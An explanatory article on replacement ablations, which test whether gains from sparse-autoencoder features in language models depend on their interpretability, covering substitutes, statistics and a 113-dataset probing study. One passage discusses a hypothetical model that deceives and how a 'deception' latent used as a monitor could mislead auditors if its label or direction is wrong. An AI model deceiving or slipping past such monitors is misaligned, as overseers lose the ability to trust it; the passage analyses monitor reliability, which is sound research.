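# Replacement ablations: testing whether interpretability gains depend on interpretable features

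## What the test asks, and the tools it compares

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. For language models, one of its main tools since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in code, and researchers have used them to build classifiers, filters, and methods for editing what a model knows or how it behaves. Some of these tools beat simpler methods. A replacement ablation tests whether that gain depends on the features being interpretable. The experimenter reruns the method with the features replaced by a substitute that nobody claims to understand, keeps everything else fixed, and measures how much of the gain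 remains.

Suppose a team wants to catch messages that ask for help with fraud. They train an SAE on a language model, have a second model describe each of its 16,000 features, pick the twenty whose descriptions mention scams or forged documents, and fit a classifier to those twenty. The classifier catches more of these messages than the company's old keyword filter, and the team credits the interpretable features. But they might have caught just as many with twenty directions found by another method, or with the model's raw activations. The keyword filter had no access to the inside of the model, so beating it doesn't show whether the gain came from the interpretable features or from having that access.

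### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call the running list the residual stream. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a "mixed running state" because it contains everything the earlier layers have added. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, written x below. It is a point in a D-dimensional space, where D ranges from several hundred to many thousands.

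A direction is a vector d of length 1 in that space. The dot product x·d measures how far x extends along d.

The usual reason for expecting a direction to mean something is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its appeal to older word models, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one gender vector separated both pairs. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this kind is well defined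 only once someone specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset.

Most of these tools need only the weak version. But that version gives no particular reason to prefer SAEs, because if gender lies along a direction, many procedures should be able to find it, including an SAE.

### Sparse autoencoders

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses the linear idea as a formula in which an activation is the sum of one vector for each concept present. An SAE is meant to recover the terms of that sum. Its dictionary can have far more entries than the activation space has dimensions. This design rests on a further hypothesis, called superposition, that networks fit in extra concepts by using directions that are almost at right angles.

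Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Up to notation, their SAE has two steps:

zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ·x + cⱼ)

x ≈ x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b

The first line is the encoder. It takes the dot product of x with a learned vector eⱼ, adds a constant, and applies ReLU, which replaces any negative result with zero. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each dictionary direction dⱼ by its zⱼ, sums the results, and adds a fixed offset b to produce the reconstruction x̂. A latent is one unit j of this network. Its encoder determines when and how strongly it is active, and its decoder direction is what it contributes to x̂. Many papers call latents "features".

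Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ‖dⱼ‖

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that most latents stay at zero for most tokens, and λ sets the trade-off between the two. The penalty includes the length ‖dⱼ‖ because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every zⱼ and lengthening every dⱼ to compensate. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each token. In both kinds of SAE, L0 is the average number of latents active at once. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, L0 was below 300 and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

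Neither term of the loss measures whether latents are interpretable. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, notes that an infinitely large SAE with one active latent at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly yet give no insight, because it would amount to a lookup table. Latents often turn out to be interpretable, but that is an empirical finding about particular SAEs and needs its own evidence.

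### Principal components, probes and edits

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a much older method for finding directions in data. The first principal component is the direction along which a large set of activations varies most. Formally, it is the unit vector p that maximises the average of (x·p)², where x is an activation with the mean subtracted. Each later component does the same among vectors at right angles to all the earlier ones, up to D components. PCA needs no labels, and nothing in it favours sparse or nameable directions. It is a fairly weak baseline. *ICA Lens* (2026) finds that another low-compute method, which looks for directions along which the distribution of values is far from a bell curve, consistently beats PCA at picking out concepts. Beating PCA therefore doesn't show that an SAE beats every method that doesn't use one.

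A linear probe does need labels. Given activations from texts that do and do not show some property, it estimates

P(property | x) = σ(w·x + a), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

and training chooses w and a to fit the labels. The weight vector w, scaled to length 1, is itself a direction. An even simpler recipe subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from the mean of the positive ones. A probe on x itself is a raw-activation probe. A sparse probe takes a small number k of latents as its input instead, and Karvonen and colleagues choose those latents by comparing how active each one is, on average, in positive and in negative examples.

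A dictionary's encoder computes every latent from x, so the latents cannot contain information that x lacks. An SAE can therefore help a classifier only by arranging that information more conveniently, for instance so that the classifier can learn from fewer labelled examples. Projecting x onto D random directions also keeps the information, because the directions will almost certainly span the whole space. A linear classifier on those D projections can then express exactly the same rules as a probe on x.

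Directions also serve for intervention. Steering adds a direction to the activation while the model runs:

x′ = x + αd,

with α setting the strength. Removal by projection takes out whatever x has along d:

x′ = x − (x·d)d.

Afterwards, x′·d is zero and the component of x perpendicular to d is unchanged. For example, if x = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), then x′ = (0, 4).

Editing a latent is nearly the same operation. To change its value from zⱼ to z′ⱼ, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference, x′ = x + (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ, which keeps the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. This is steering along dⱼ. Setting a latent to zero, however, is not quite the same as removing dⱼ by projection. The value zⱼ comes from the encoder and need not equal x·dⱼ, so x can still have a component along dⱼ when latent j is off.

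All of these formulas accept any vector of the right length as the direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used this fact to run a control on an open-weight Llama model. Adding a direction from a linear probe raised a target behaviour from 0% to 86%, while adding a random direction of equal size had no effect. The result therefore depended heavily on the choice of direction, which was found without an SAE.

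### How latents get their descriptions

An SAE's latents are numbered but not named. There can be millions of them, too many for people to name by hand, so a language model does it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) first record where each latent is active over ten million tokens of text. They then show an "explainer" model 40 short passages that activate the latent, with the active tokens highlighted, and ask what the passages have in common. For a latent active on phrases like "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", the explanation was roughly that these are words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

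A second model, the scorer, receives the description and predicts the latent's activity on other passages. In detection scoring, it judges whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. In simulation, it estimates the activity at every token, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the true values.

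Such a score measures how well a description predicts when a latent is active, not what happens when someone changes the latent. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this gap and give the example of a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple pattern in the input explains when it is active. The scores are also fragile. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of texts, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording together moved scores more than the type of SAE did. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested a rule that doesn't use the description and checks only whether the middle token carries a mark. On one public set of fuzzing items, the rule reached 0.979 balanced accuracy, against 0.838 for the language models, though Chen had to reconstruct the marks. *Sanity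 Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores nearly as high for SAEs with parts frozen at random values as for fully trained ones. That result is reason enough to ask for a second kind of evidence, such as success at a task.

### Three claims behind one win

The fraud filter's better performance than the keyword list could support three claims. The twenty latents might supply better directions than other methods would have. Their descriptions might have helped the team choose the right twenty. Or the latents might reflect a variable the model learned and uses when it processes a message about fraud. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies of SAEs, similarly distinguish between usefulness on a task, meaningful descriptions and faithfulness to the model's computation, and note that none of these follows from another by definition.

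The claim about better directions is only comparative, and it can be true for reasons unrelated to interpretability. For example, a classifier with few training examples may do better with sparse inputs, whatever those inputs mean.

The claim about descriptions can hold only if someone used them. Karvonen and colleagues' sparse-probing method selects latents using labelled examples, so the probe would score the same if every description were blank. Where descriptions are used, the evidence is mixed. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared whole SAEs and found almost no relation between their latents' interpretability scores and how much selecting good latents improved steering (a rank correlation of about −0.07). In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got SAE steering to work nearly as well as a light form of fine-tuning, using latents that a supervised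 procedure had selected and labelled. They also report that the interpretability-based parts of their procedure, used alone, pick latents that cause what their labels describe. That counts in favour of the descriptions, but the headline result also used supervision.

A catalogue of described latents could also be useful even if its directions were no better than average. Lamsiyah and colleagues would start with an ordinary supervised probe when the target is known in advance. They see a stronger case for SAEs when a reusable vocabulary lets people discover things they had not thought to look for, a benefit that a test on one fixed task does not measure.

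Task success is weakest as evidence of what a model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics appeared to detect social emotions in a dead fish. The paper shows that a probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews, with better than trivial accuracy, from the activations of a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Decoding a concept from an activation therefore does not show that the network computes it.

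Successful edits can mislead in the same way, as a toy example from Lamsiyah and colleagues shows. An activation has three coordinates, and the model's output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the third coordinate accounts for the whole difference. The first coordinate also differs between A and B, but it doesn't affect the output. Replacing B's component along d = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with A's turns B into (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1. The third coordinate is still 0, although the output is the same as if the edit had changed it to A's value. A's component along d comes entirely from the first coordinate, and adding it to B raises the output only by changing the second coordinate, which was 0 on both inputs.

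A replacement ablation directly tests the claim about better directions. To test whether the descriptions matter, the substitute must be a set of latents that someone chose without using the descriptions. To test whether what the model learned matters, the substitute must come from something that has learned little or nothing.

The distinction matters when a developer offers an interpretability result as safety evidence. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content. They cautioned against reading too much into this, since knowing about lies differs from lying, and said they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether their features capture the model's computation. Suppose a developer reports that a latent labeled "deception" stayed at zero throughout testing. If the model relies on that latent's direction whenever it deceives, the result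 gives some reason for confidence about untested situations. If the direction only happened to separate honest from deceptive examples in one dataset, the developer has a useful classifier with a known error rate on that dataset, but it gives no more assurance elsewhere than a probe that is far easier to build. And if the label is wrong, an auditor who trusts it will mistakenly believe that the developer is monitoring for deception.

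## How to build a replacement ablation

The fraud filter has five parts: a source of directions (the SAE), a rule for selecting among them (the twenty latents with relevant descriptions), a way of using them (a classifier reads their values), a set of labels (messages people have marked as fraudulent or harmless), and a number of options searched (16,000). A replacement ablation changes only the source of directions. If the team replaced the SAE with principal components and also switched to a stronger classifier, nobody could tell which of the two had changed the score.

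Keeping the other parts unchanged takes care, because a substitute often lacks something those parts depend on. Principal components have no descriptions, so the team can't pick the twenty that mention scams, and there are at most D components in total. The team could rank the components on labelled messages, but then the substitute's selection would use labels that the original selection didn't. It is cleaner to have the same explainer model describe the components and apply the same rule to those descriptions. For steering, the layer, tokens and strength are part of how a direction is used, so they have to stay the same too.

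### Earlier controls for probes

Researchers faced a similar problem with probes before SAEs existed. Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from a model's activations with 97% accuracy. The activations may represent grammar, or the probe may have memorised which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the activations and replaced the labels. In their control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag for that word in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can score well only by memorising each word's tag.

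Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The neural network's score on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network predicted random tags almost as well.

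Random labels are an imperfect control, because a probe's score on them may depend on the activations as well as on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence indicated the opposite, and the paper questions whether a score on random labels depends only on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's results support that doubt. Their linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on its first, and they suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. If so, the activations also affect the control score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) keeps Hewitt and Liang's control tasks but scores a probe by how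 compactly it can encode the labels instead of by accuracy alone, so memorising makes the code longer.

A good control keeps the suspected shortcut and removes everything else a probe could learn from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will let the model recover the answer. Early activations succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by learning only each activation's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on success labels shuffled among activations from the same position. For a Llama model, the probes trained on real labels scored an average of 0.284 higher than the controls in AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

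*Amnesic Probing* (2020) replaces the directions themselves. It removes the directions that encode some property, such as part of speech, and measures how much worse the language model's predictions get. Then it removes the same number of random directions. If the random removal does less harm, the paper concludes that the targeted directions were important. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random removal did more harm than the original targeted method in two of three cases, so the targeted method's damage in those two cases was not evidence that the model used the property. Two removal methods that were more precise did more harm than random removal in all three cases.

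### What to put in place of the features

The usual substitutes differ in what they keep from the original method, and therefore in which explanation of the win they test.

| Substitute | What it keeps | What it removes | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random directions | Access to the activations | Any fit to the data | Better directions (weak test) |
| Random directions matched to the activation covariance | The overall spread of the activations | Any choice of direction within that spread | Better directions |
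| Random or unrelated latents from the same SAE | The dictionary and its encoder | The reason for choosing these latents | Useful descriptions, if people chose by description |
| Principal components | A fit to the activations | Sparsity, and a dictionary larger than D | Better directions |
| Neurons | The model's own units | The learned dictionary | Better directions |
| Raw-activation probe | All the information in the activation | The dictionary | Better directions (strong test) |
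| Frozen SAE | The SAE's form and sparsity | Most learning in the frozen part | Better directions |
| SAE trained on a randomized network | The text, the architecture and the SAE's training | What the model learned | A variable the model learned |

An isotropic random direction is equally likely to point any way, but real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, measured how much this difference matters in GPT-2 small. At layer 6, they moved activations the same distance along various directions, over about 2 million tokens, and recorded how much the next-token probabilities changed. SAE latents always changed them more than isotropic directions did. They then drew pairs of random points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, and used the difference between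 the points in each pair as the direction. Some SAEs' latents had more effect than these matched directions and some had less, depending on the type of SAE and its L0, so part of the latents' apparent advantage came from the distribution of the activations.

The same work shows how a substitute can accidentally be too strong. In earlier experiments, the random direction ran from the current activation to a random point. Every push therefore also subtracted some of the current activation, which has a large effect of its own. Lee and Heimersheim removed the subtraction and found that the matched random directions had less effect than before.

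Using random latents from the same SAE is a special case, because it keeps the dictionary and changes only which latents are selected. For the fraud filter, twenty random latents are a weak baseline, since most would have nothing to do with messages about money or documents. Beating them shows that selection matters, which few people would doubt. A fairer baseline would be twenty latents that someone chose using labelled examples, without seeing the descriptions.

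Neurons are the individual numbers inside the model's layers. Many respond to several unrelated things, but some are easy to describe, so replacing SAE features with neurons doesn't always remove interpretability. If neurons worked as well as the SAE features, that would show that the learned dictionary didn't help with the task, but interpretability might still have helped.

A frozen SAE has its encoder or decoder fixed at random values. In one version from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the decoder can change during training, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting values. A frozen SAE still takes activations from a trained model, unlike an SAE trained on a randomized network.

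A substitute can match the original features even when those features are meaningful. Suppose the weight vector of a raw-activation probe has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the decoder direction of a latent described as "fraud". The probe would match the latent's score because it had found nearly the same direction. The team didn't need an SAE to find that direction, but the latent could still represent fraud. Reporting the cosine similarity takes little effort, and it distinguishes this case from one where two unrelated directions work equally well.

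### The retained share

Let B be the score with no tool, T the score with the original features, and S the score with the substitute. The retained share is

R = (S − B) / (T − B).

Suppose a model does what the experimenter wants on 20% of prompts without steering, 60% when steered with interpretable latents, and 50% when steered with substitute directions. Then R = (50 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.75, so three quarters of the gain remains without the interpretable features. R is 0 if the substitute produces no gain, 1 if it matches the original, above 1 if it does better, and negative if it does worse than no tool.

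R depends on the choice of B. If B is the score of a simpler rival method, say 45, the same experiment gives R = 5/15, or about 0.33. R is also unstable when the original gain is small. Scores of 20, 24 and 23 for B, T and S give 0.75 again, but one point of noise in T could change R to 1 or 0.6.

Suppose S and T each have a standard error of 4 points. The difference T − S is 10, and if the errors are independent, its standard error is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. The 95% interval is 10 ± 11, from −1 to 21. It includes zero, so we can't conclude that the interpretable latents are better. It also includes 20, which would mean that half the gain depended on them. If we treat B as exact, the interval for R is about 0.53 to 1.03. Testing both sets of directions on the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt will usually narrow the interval.

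A non-significant difference does not show that the features don't matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes how papers across the life sciences often report a real effect as "no effect" when it is hard to detect with the available data. No statistical test can establish that a difference is exactly zero, but one can test whether it is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure. The experimenter first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference worth caring about, then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the true difference is above −δ and below +δ. If both succeed at the 5% level, the experimenter can treat the methods as equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

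With a margin of 5 points, the invented experiment fails, since its 90% interval is 10 ± 9.3. It would have failed even if S and T had come out equal, because an interval of ±9.3 doesn't fit inside ±5. A team can calculate how many prompts it needs before running the experiment. Here, the standard error on each score would have to fall to about 2.1, which takes about three and a half times as many prompts, or more if the observed difference isn't zero.

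Researchers have to set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they can widen it until the result fits. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a medical example. On a 100 mm scale of back pain, researchers take 9 mm as the smallest difference that matters, because at about that point patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". For the fraud filter, the margin might be the smallest number of extra missed messages that would lead the company to pay to train and maintain an SAE.

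Random substitutes add variation, since a single draw of random directions may score well by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a p-value for comparisons with randomized networks, and the same formula works for random directions. If K of N random versions score at least as well as the original, the p-value is (K + 1)/(N + 1). It can't go below 0.5 with one draw, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws.

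### Searching a large dictionary

A method that picks the best latent out of tens of thousands will find something that looks good even if nothing is there. Take m latents that are independent of the label and of one another, and score each by its correlation with the label on n examples. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, show that for large m the square of the largest correlation, multiplied by n, is close to 2 ln m − ln ln m. Dropping the smaller term gives

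r ≈ √(2 ln m / n).

For 73,728 latents and 1,000 examples, this is 0.15, or 0.14 with the smaller term included. A single latent chosen in advance would typically have a correlation of about 0.03. Fan and colleagues also consider picking several predictors at once, which makes the effect much larger. By their approximation, which is rough at this size, a fitted combination of the best twenty latents would correlate with pure noise at about 0.55. Real latents are not independent, but correlated predictors changed the results only modestly in Fan and colleagues' simulations.

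Fresh test examples remove this chance component, and most careful papers use them, but they don't make the comparison fair. If the SAE method takes the best of 73,728 latents and the control uses one random direction, some of the SAE's advantage may be real but due only to the number of candidates. The control should search 73,728 random directions with the same rule. This won't help it much, because in a model where D is 2,304, the best of them has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with any given target, by the same formula with D in place of n.

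A search can also find a latent that works on held-out data for a reason missing from its description. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* concludes that SAEs can favour simple cues that occur alongside reasoning. These cues also appear in held-out data, so accuracy there doesn't reveal the problem.

The best-of-many effect also distorts a common check on SAEs, which is to train one twice from different random starting points and see whether the same latents appear. The simplest score takes each decoder direction in one SAE, finds its highest cosine similarity with any direction in the other, and averages the results. Two unrelated random dictionaries score well above zero because each direction is matched with the most similar of many candidates. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, calculates this floor from the geometry of random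 vectors. In a small network trained on modular arithmetic, SAEs levelled off at 0.73, which was 2.44 times the random score, so the floor was about 0.30. Reconstruction had stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports cases in which reconstruction seemed to have finished improving while similarity was still within 1.5% of the random value.

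Stricter scores pair the latents one to one. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as shared only if the encoders and the decoders independently produce the same pairing and both similarities exceed 0.7. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet even the SAEs trained on the least data stayed close to the reference on reconstruction and on classification with a single latent.

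This is nearly a replacement ablation. Most of the latents changed but the classification score hardly did, which suggests that the score doesn't depend on a particular dictionary. But the few latents the classifiers used could have been among the matched ones. Ghosh and colleagues also cite evidence that unstable latents from different runs span similar spaces, so the SAEs may represent the same information in different coordinates.

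### Matching the substitute to the original

A difference in the size of edits can be mistaken for a difference in their quality. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) gives an example in which adjusting for edit size reversed the result. Setting latent j to zero moves the activation by zⱼ times the length of its decoder direction. The median move was 3.60 for the tenth of latents active least often and 14.76 for the tenth active most often. Noël compared the rarest tenth in a trained SAE with latents of similar frequency in a random dictionary, measuring how much removing each one changed the model's predictions. The trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of edit length. Both differences were statistically significant.

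Dividing an edit's effect by its length can also bias the comparison. Lee and Heimersheim found that small edits barely change predictions, but that beyond this range predictions change roughly in proportion to the added length, so the effect per unit of length depends on the size of the edit. It is safer to apply both edits at the same length, or to compare them over a range of lengths. Length can also distort comparisons that involve no intervention. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), which studies only the geometry of SAE dictionaries, first scales every decoder and control to unit length, because lengths alone can shift its measure by more than any trained dictionary exceeded its control.

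When a method removes directions, the experimenter should also match the number of directions and the amount of variance removed. An isotropic random direction accounts for 1/D of the variance on average, while the first principal component accounts for the most variance of any single direction. Removing twenty components can therefore take out a very different amount of variance from removing twenty latents. For classifiers, a raw-activation probe uses all D coordinates, while a sparse probe may use twenty latents. Comparing them changes both the dictionary and the number of inputs, and a second run with equal numbers of inputs separates the two effects.

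The easiest mistake is to give the replacement labels that the original method didn't use. If the original team picked its latents by description alone, a probe trained on labels that beats them may only show that labels are useful. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing SAE probes with raw-activation probes that have the same information. In practice, this means using the same labelled messages to select the latents and fit their classifier as to train the raw-activation probe. The SAE also has the advantage of training on millions or billions of unlabelled tokens, but principal components can be fitted to the same tokens.

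The substitute should also get the same tuning as the SAE. If researchers tried ten strengths and five layers for the SAE, they should try the same fifty combinations for the substitute and choose the best one on data outside the final test. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a language-steering benchmark in which directions from raw activations scored twice as high as SAE directions. They decline to attribute the gap to the SAE because the two methods had different options available and their best settings used different layers.

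### Metrics that hardly move

A replacement ablation on a poor metric will show similar results regardless of the features used. Suppose the metric averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. A method that does nothing scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, which averages to 50%. Two methods that score 52% and 53% are therefore both barely better than doing nothing.

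Noise can also hide differences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench by rerunning each on one fixed SAE with new random seeds, comparing it with the known answer on synthetic SAEs, and checking whether it distinguished earlier from later stages of training. Two metrics failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using either. Both measure how switching off a few latents affects a classifier. One of them, targeted probe perturbation, also stayed close to its reference value in experiments by Ghosh and colleagues with as little as 1% of the data.

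When a frozen SAE matches a trained one, the trained features may be no better for the task, or the metric may be too insensitive to detect the improvement. Defenders of SAEs can therefore reasonably dispute some negative results. Noël leans towards the second explanation, writing that current tests cannot yet distinguish trained dictionaries from matched baselines. Researchers can check the metric by including a substitute that should fail, such as isotropic random directions, and a method that should succeed, such as a probe with plenty of labels. If the metric clearly separates those two but still gives the trained and frozen SAEs similar scores, insensitivity is a poor explanation.

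### Where to measure

To measure what a latent does, researchers often set it to zero at one token and record how much the model's predictions change. A latent may be active at a hundred tokens in the test texts, and by convention researchers use the one where it is most active. The SAE's encoder determines which token that is, so replacing the SAE also changes where the effect is measured. Noël found information about token position in only one of five published papers that measure effects this way, and that paper used a single hand-picked token.

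Noël trained six SAEs from the same random starting values, with one training choice different in each, so each latent began as the same direction in all six. On Gemma-2-2B, a pair of these SAEs chose the same token for a latent 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a random choice among the tokens where the latent was active. Google's released SAEs for the model agreed more often, on 30% to 48% of the latents that Noël could match between them. When the amount of test text grew sixteenfold, agreement among the six fell from 18.1% to 10.0%, because there were more tokens to choose from.

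Noël then estimated how much of the variation in measured effects came from apparent differences between SAEs for particular latents. When each SAE used its own tokens, this share was 7.6% on Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% on the smaller Gemma-3-1B. When all six used common tokens, it fell to 0.0% and 2.4% for the same latents. A different rule for choosing the common tokens gave 0.0% and 6.3%, so the size of the correction on the smaller model depends partly on the rule. The largest share of the variation, 67.4%, was between tokens for the same latent in the same SAE, which is a good reason to average over several tokens even when not comparing SAEs. Both models are from one family, Noël's SAEs were trained on only 12 million tokens each, and the analysis had to exclude latents that were never active at a common token in all six.

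A replacement ablation should choose which tokens to intervene on by a rule that treats the original and the substitute alike. Random directions require such a rule because almost any activation has some component along a random direction, so there is no natural set of "active" tokens. Lee and Heimersheim perturbed the activations at every token in the text, and for the SAE they used latents that were inactive in the passage, so neither dictionary determined where they intervened.

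The token at which the experimenter reads the result also matters. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines 548 cases in which setting a latent to zero had a non-negligible effect on a score read at the final token. In 213 of them, the latent was inactive at that token and acted through earlier ones, so a probe reading latents only at the final token would have predicted no effect. Setting a latent to its average value instead of zero changes the activation even where the latent was inactive, and it left no such cases in this setting. Including the token that opens every text can also distort a comparison. Noël found that doing so changed the share of variance explained by one of Google's SAEs from 0.863 to −3.5, because the SAE reconstructs that token badly and the token's activation is very large.

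## Concept probes on 113 datasets: latents against raw activations

Probing is one of the easiest settings for a replacement ablation, because the classifier's input can change from latents to raw activations while the model, texts and labels stay the same. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The labels record, for example, whether a historical figure was a politician, whether a message is spam, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The main experiments used Google's open model Gemma-2-9B and the SAEs Google had released for it. A smaller replication used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B.

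The team expected SAEs to help most when the training data were poor. A raw-activation probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights to fit, one for each coordinate of the activation. With fifty labelled examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and most of them do badly on new texts. If a latent already tracks the concept being probed, such as politicians, a probe that reads only a few latents has far less to learn. The experiments therefore covered four difficult conditions as well as the standard one: scarce data, unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and covariate shift, in which the test texts differ systematically from the training texts. The team's post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* gives a broader motive. Most studies judged SAEs by proxies such as reconstruction error, and the post argues that without a measurable improvement on a useful task, it isn't clear that the field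 understands models any better.

### From latents to a sparse probe

A sparse probe takes three steps. The experimenter runs each text through the model and the SAE's encoder, and records every latent's value at the last token. Each latent then gets a score from the training examples,

sⱼ = |mean of zⱼ over positive examples − mean of zⱼ over negative examples|,

and the k latents with the highest scores become the inputs to a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as the linear probe described earlier. Kantamneni and colleagues mainly used k = 16 and k = 128.

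The selection step weakens the argument about scarce data. A sparse probe has fewer weights to fit, but choosing its latents means searching a very large dictionary using the same few labels. One of the SAEs had 131,000 latents. By Fan and colleagues' formula, the best of that many independent, irrelevant latents would correlate with the labels at nearly 0.5 on 100 examples. The true figure is probably lower, because real latents are correlated and mostly inactive.

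Five baseline methods use the raw activation. Logistic regression, the ordinary linear probe, was most often the best of the five. PCA regression fits a linear classifier to up to 100 of the activation's leading principal components, and is the closest baseline to simply swapping one set of directions for another. Nearest neighbours classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training activations. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, and the fifth baseline is a small neural network.

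All the probes used layer 20, where the baselines performed best. Dictionary size hardly mattered for the SAE probes, but less sparsity helped. Probes did better when the SAE used more latents per token (a higher L0), and on almost every dataset accuracy rose with k, the number of latents the probe could use.

### The quiver of arrows

With several SAEs, several values of k and more than a hundred datasets, one could easily find an SAE probe that beats the baselines on the test examples. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a procedure they call the quiver of arrows, where each arrow is a probing method a practitioner could use.

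They tuned each baseline's settings on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of both the training and test sets. They then picked the baseline with the highest validation score and recorded its test score. They added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. The contribution of SAEs on that dataset is the second test score minus the first. Scores are AUC, the same measure as the AUROC mentioned earlier, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5.

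Suppose the best baseline scores 0.93 on validation and 0.91 on test. An SAE probe with k = 16 scores 0.92 on both, and one with k = 128 scores 0.94 on validation and 0.90 on test. The k = 128 probe has the best validation score, so we choose it from the larger quiver, and the contribution of SAEs is 0.90 − 0.91 = −0.01. A researcher who chose by test score would instead report the k = 16 probe and a gain of 0.01, but a practitioner with only the validation scores could not have obtained that gain. If no SAE probe had beaten 0.93 on validation, the contribution would have been zero.

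The validation method depended on the size of the training set. With more than 128 examples, the team held out a fifth of the data for validation. With 13 to 128, they used six-fold cross-validation, training on five sixths of the examples and scoring the rest, in rotation. With 4 to 12, they held out two examples at a time. With three or fewer, they had to choose by the score on the training examples.

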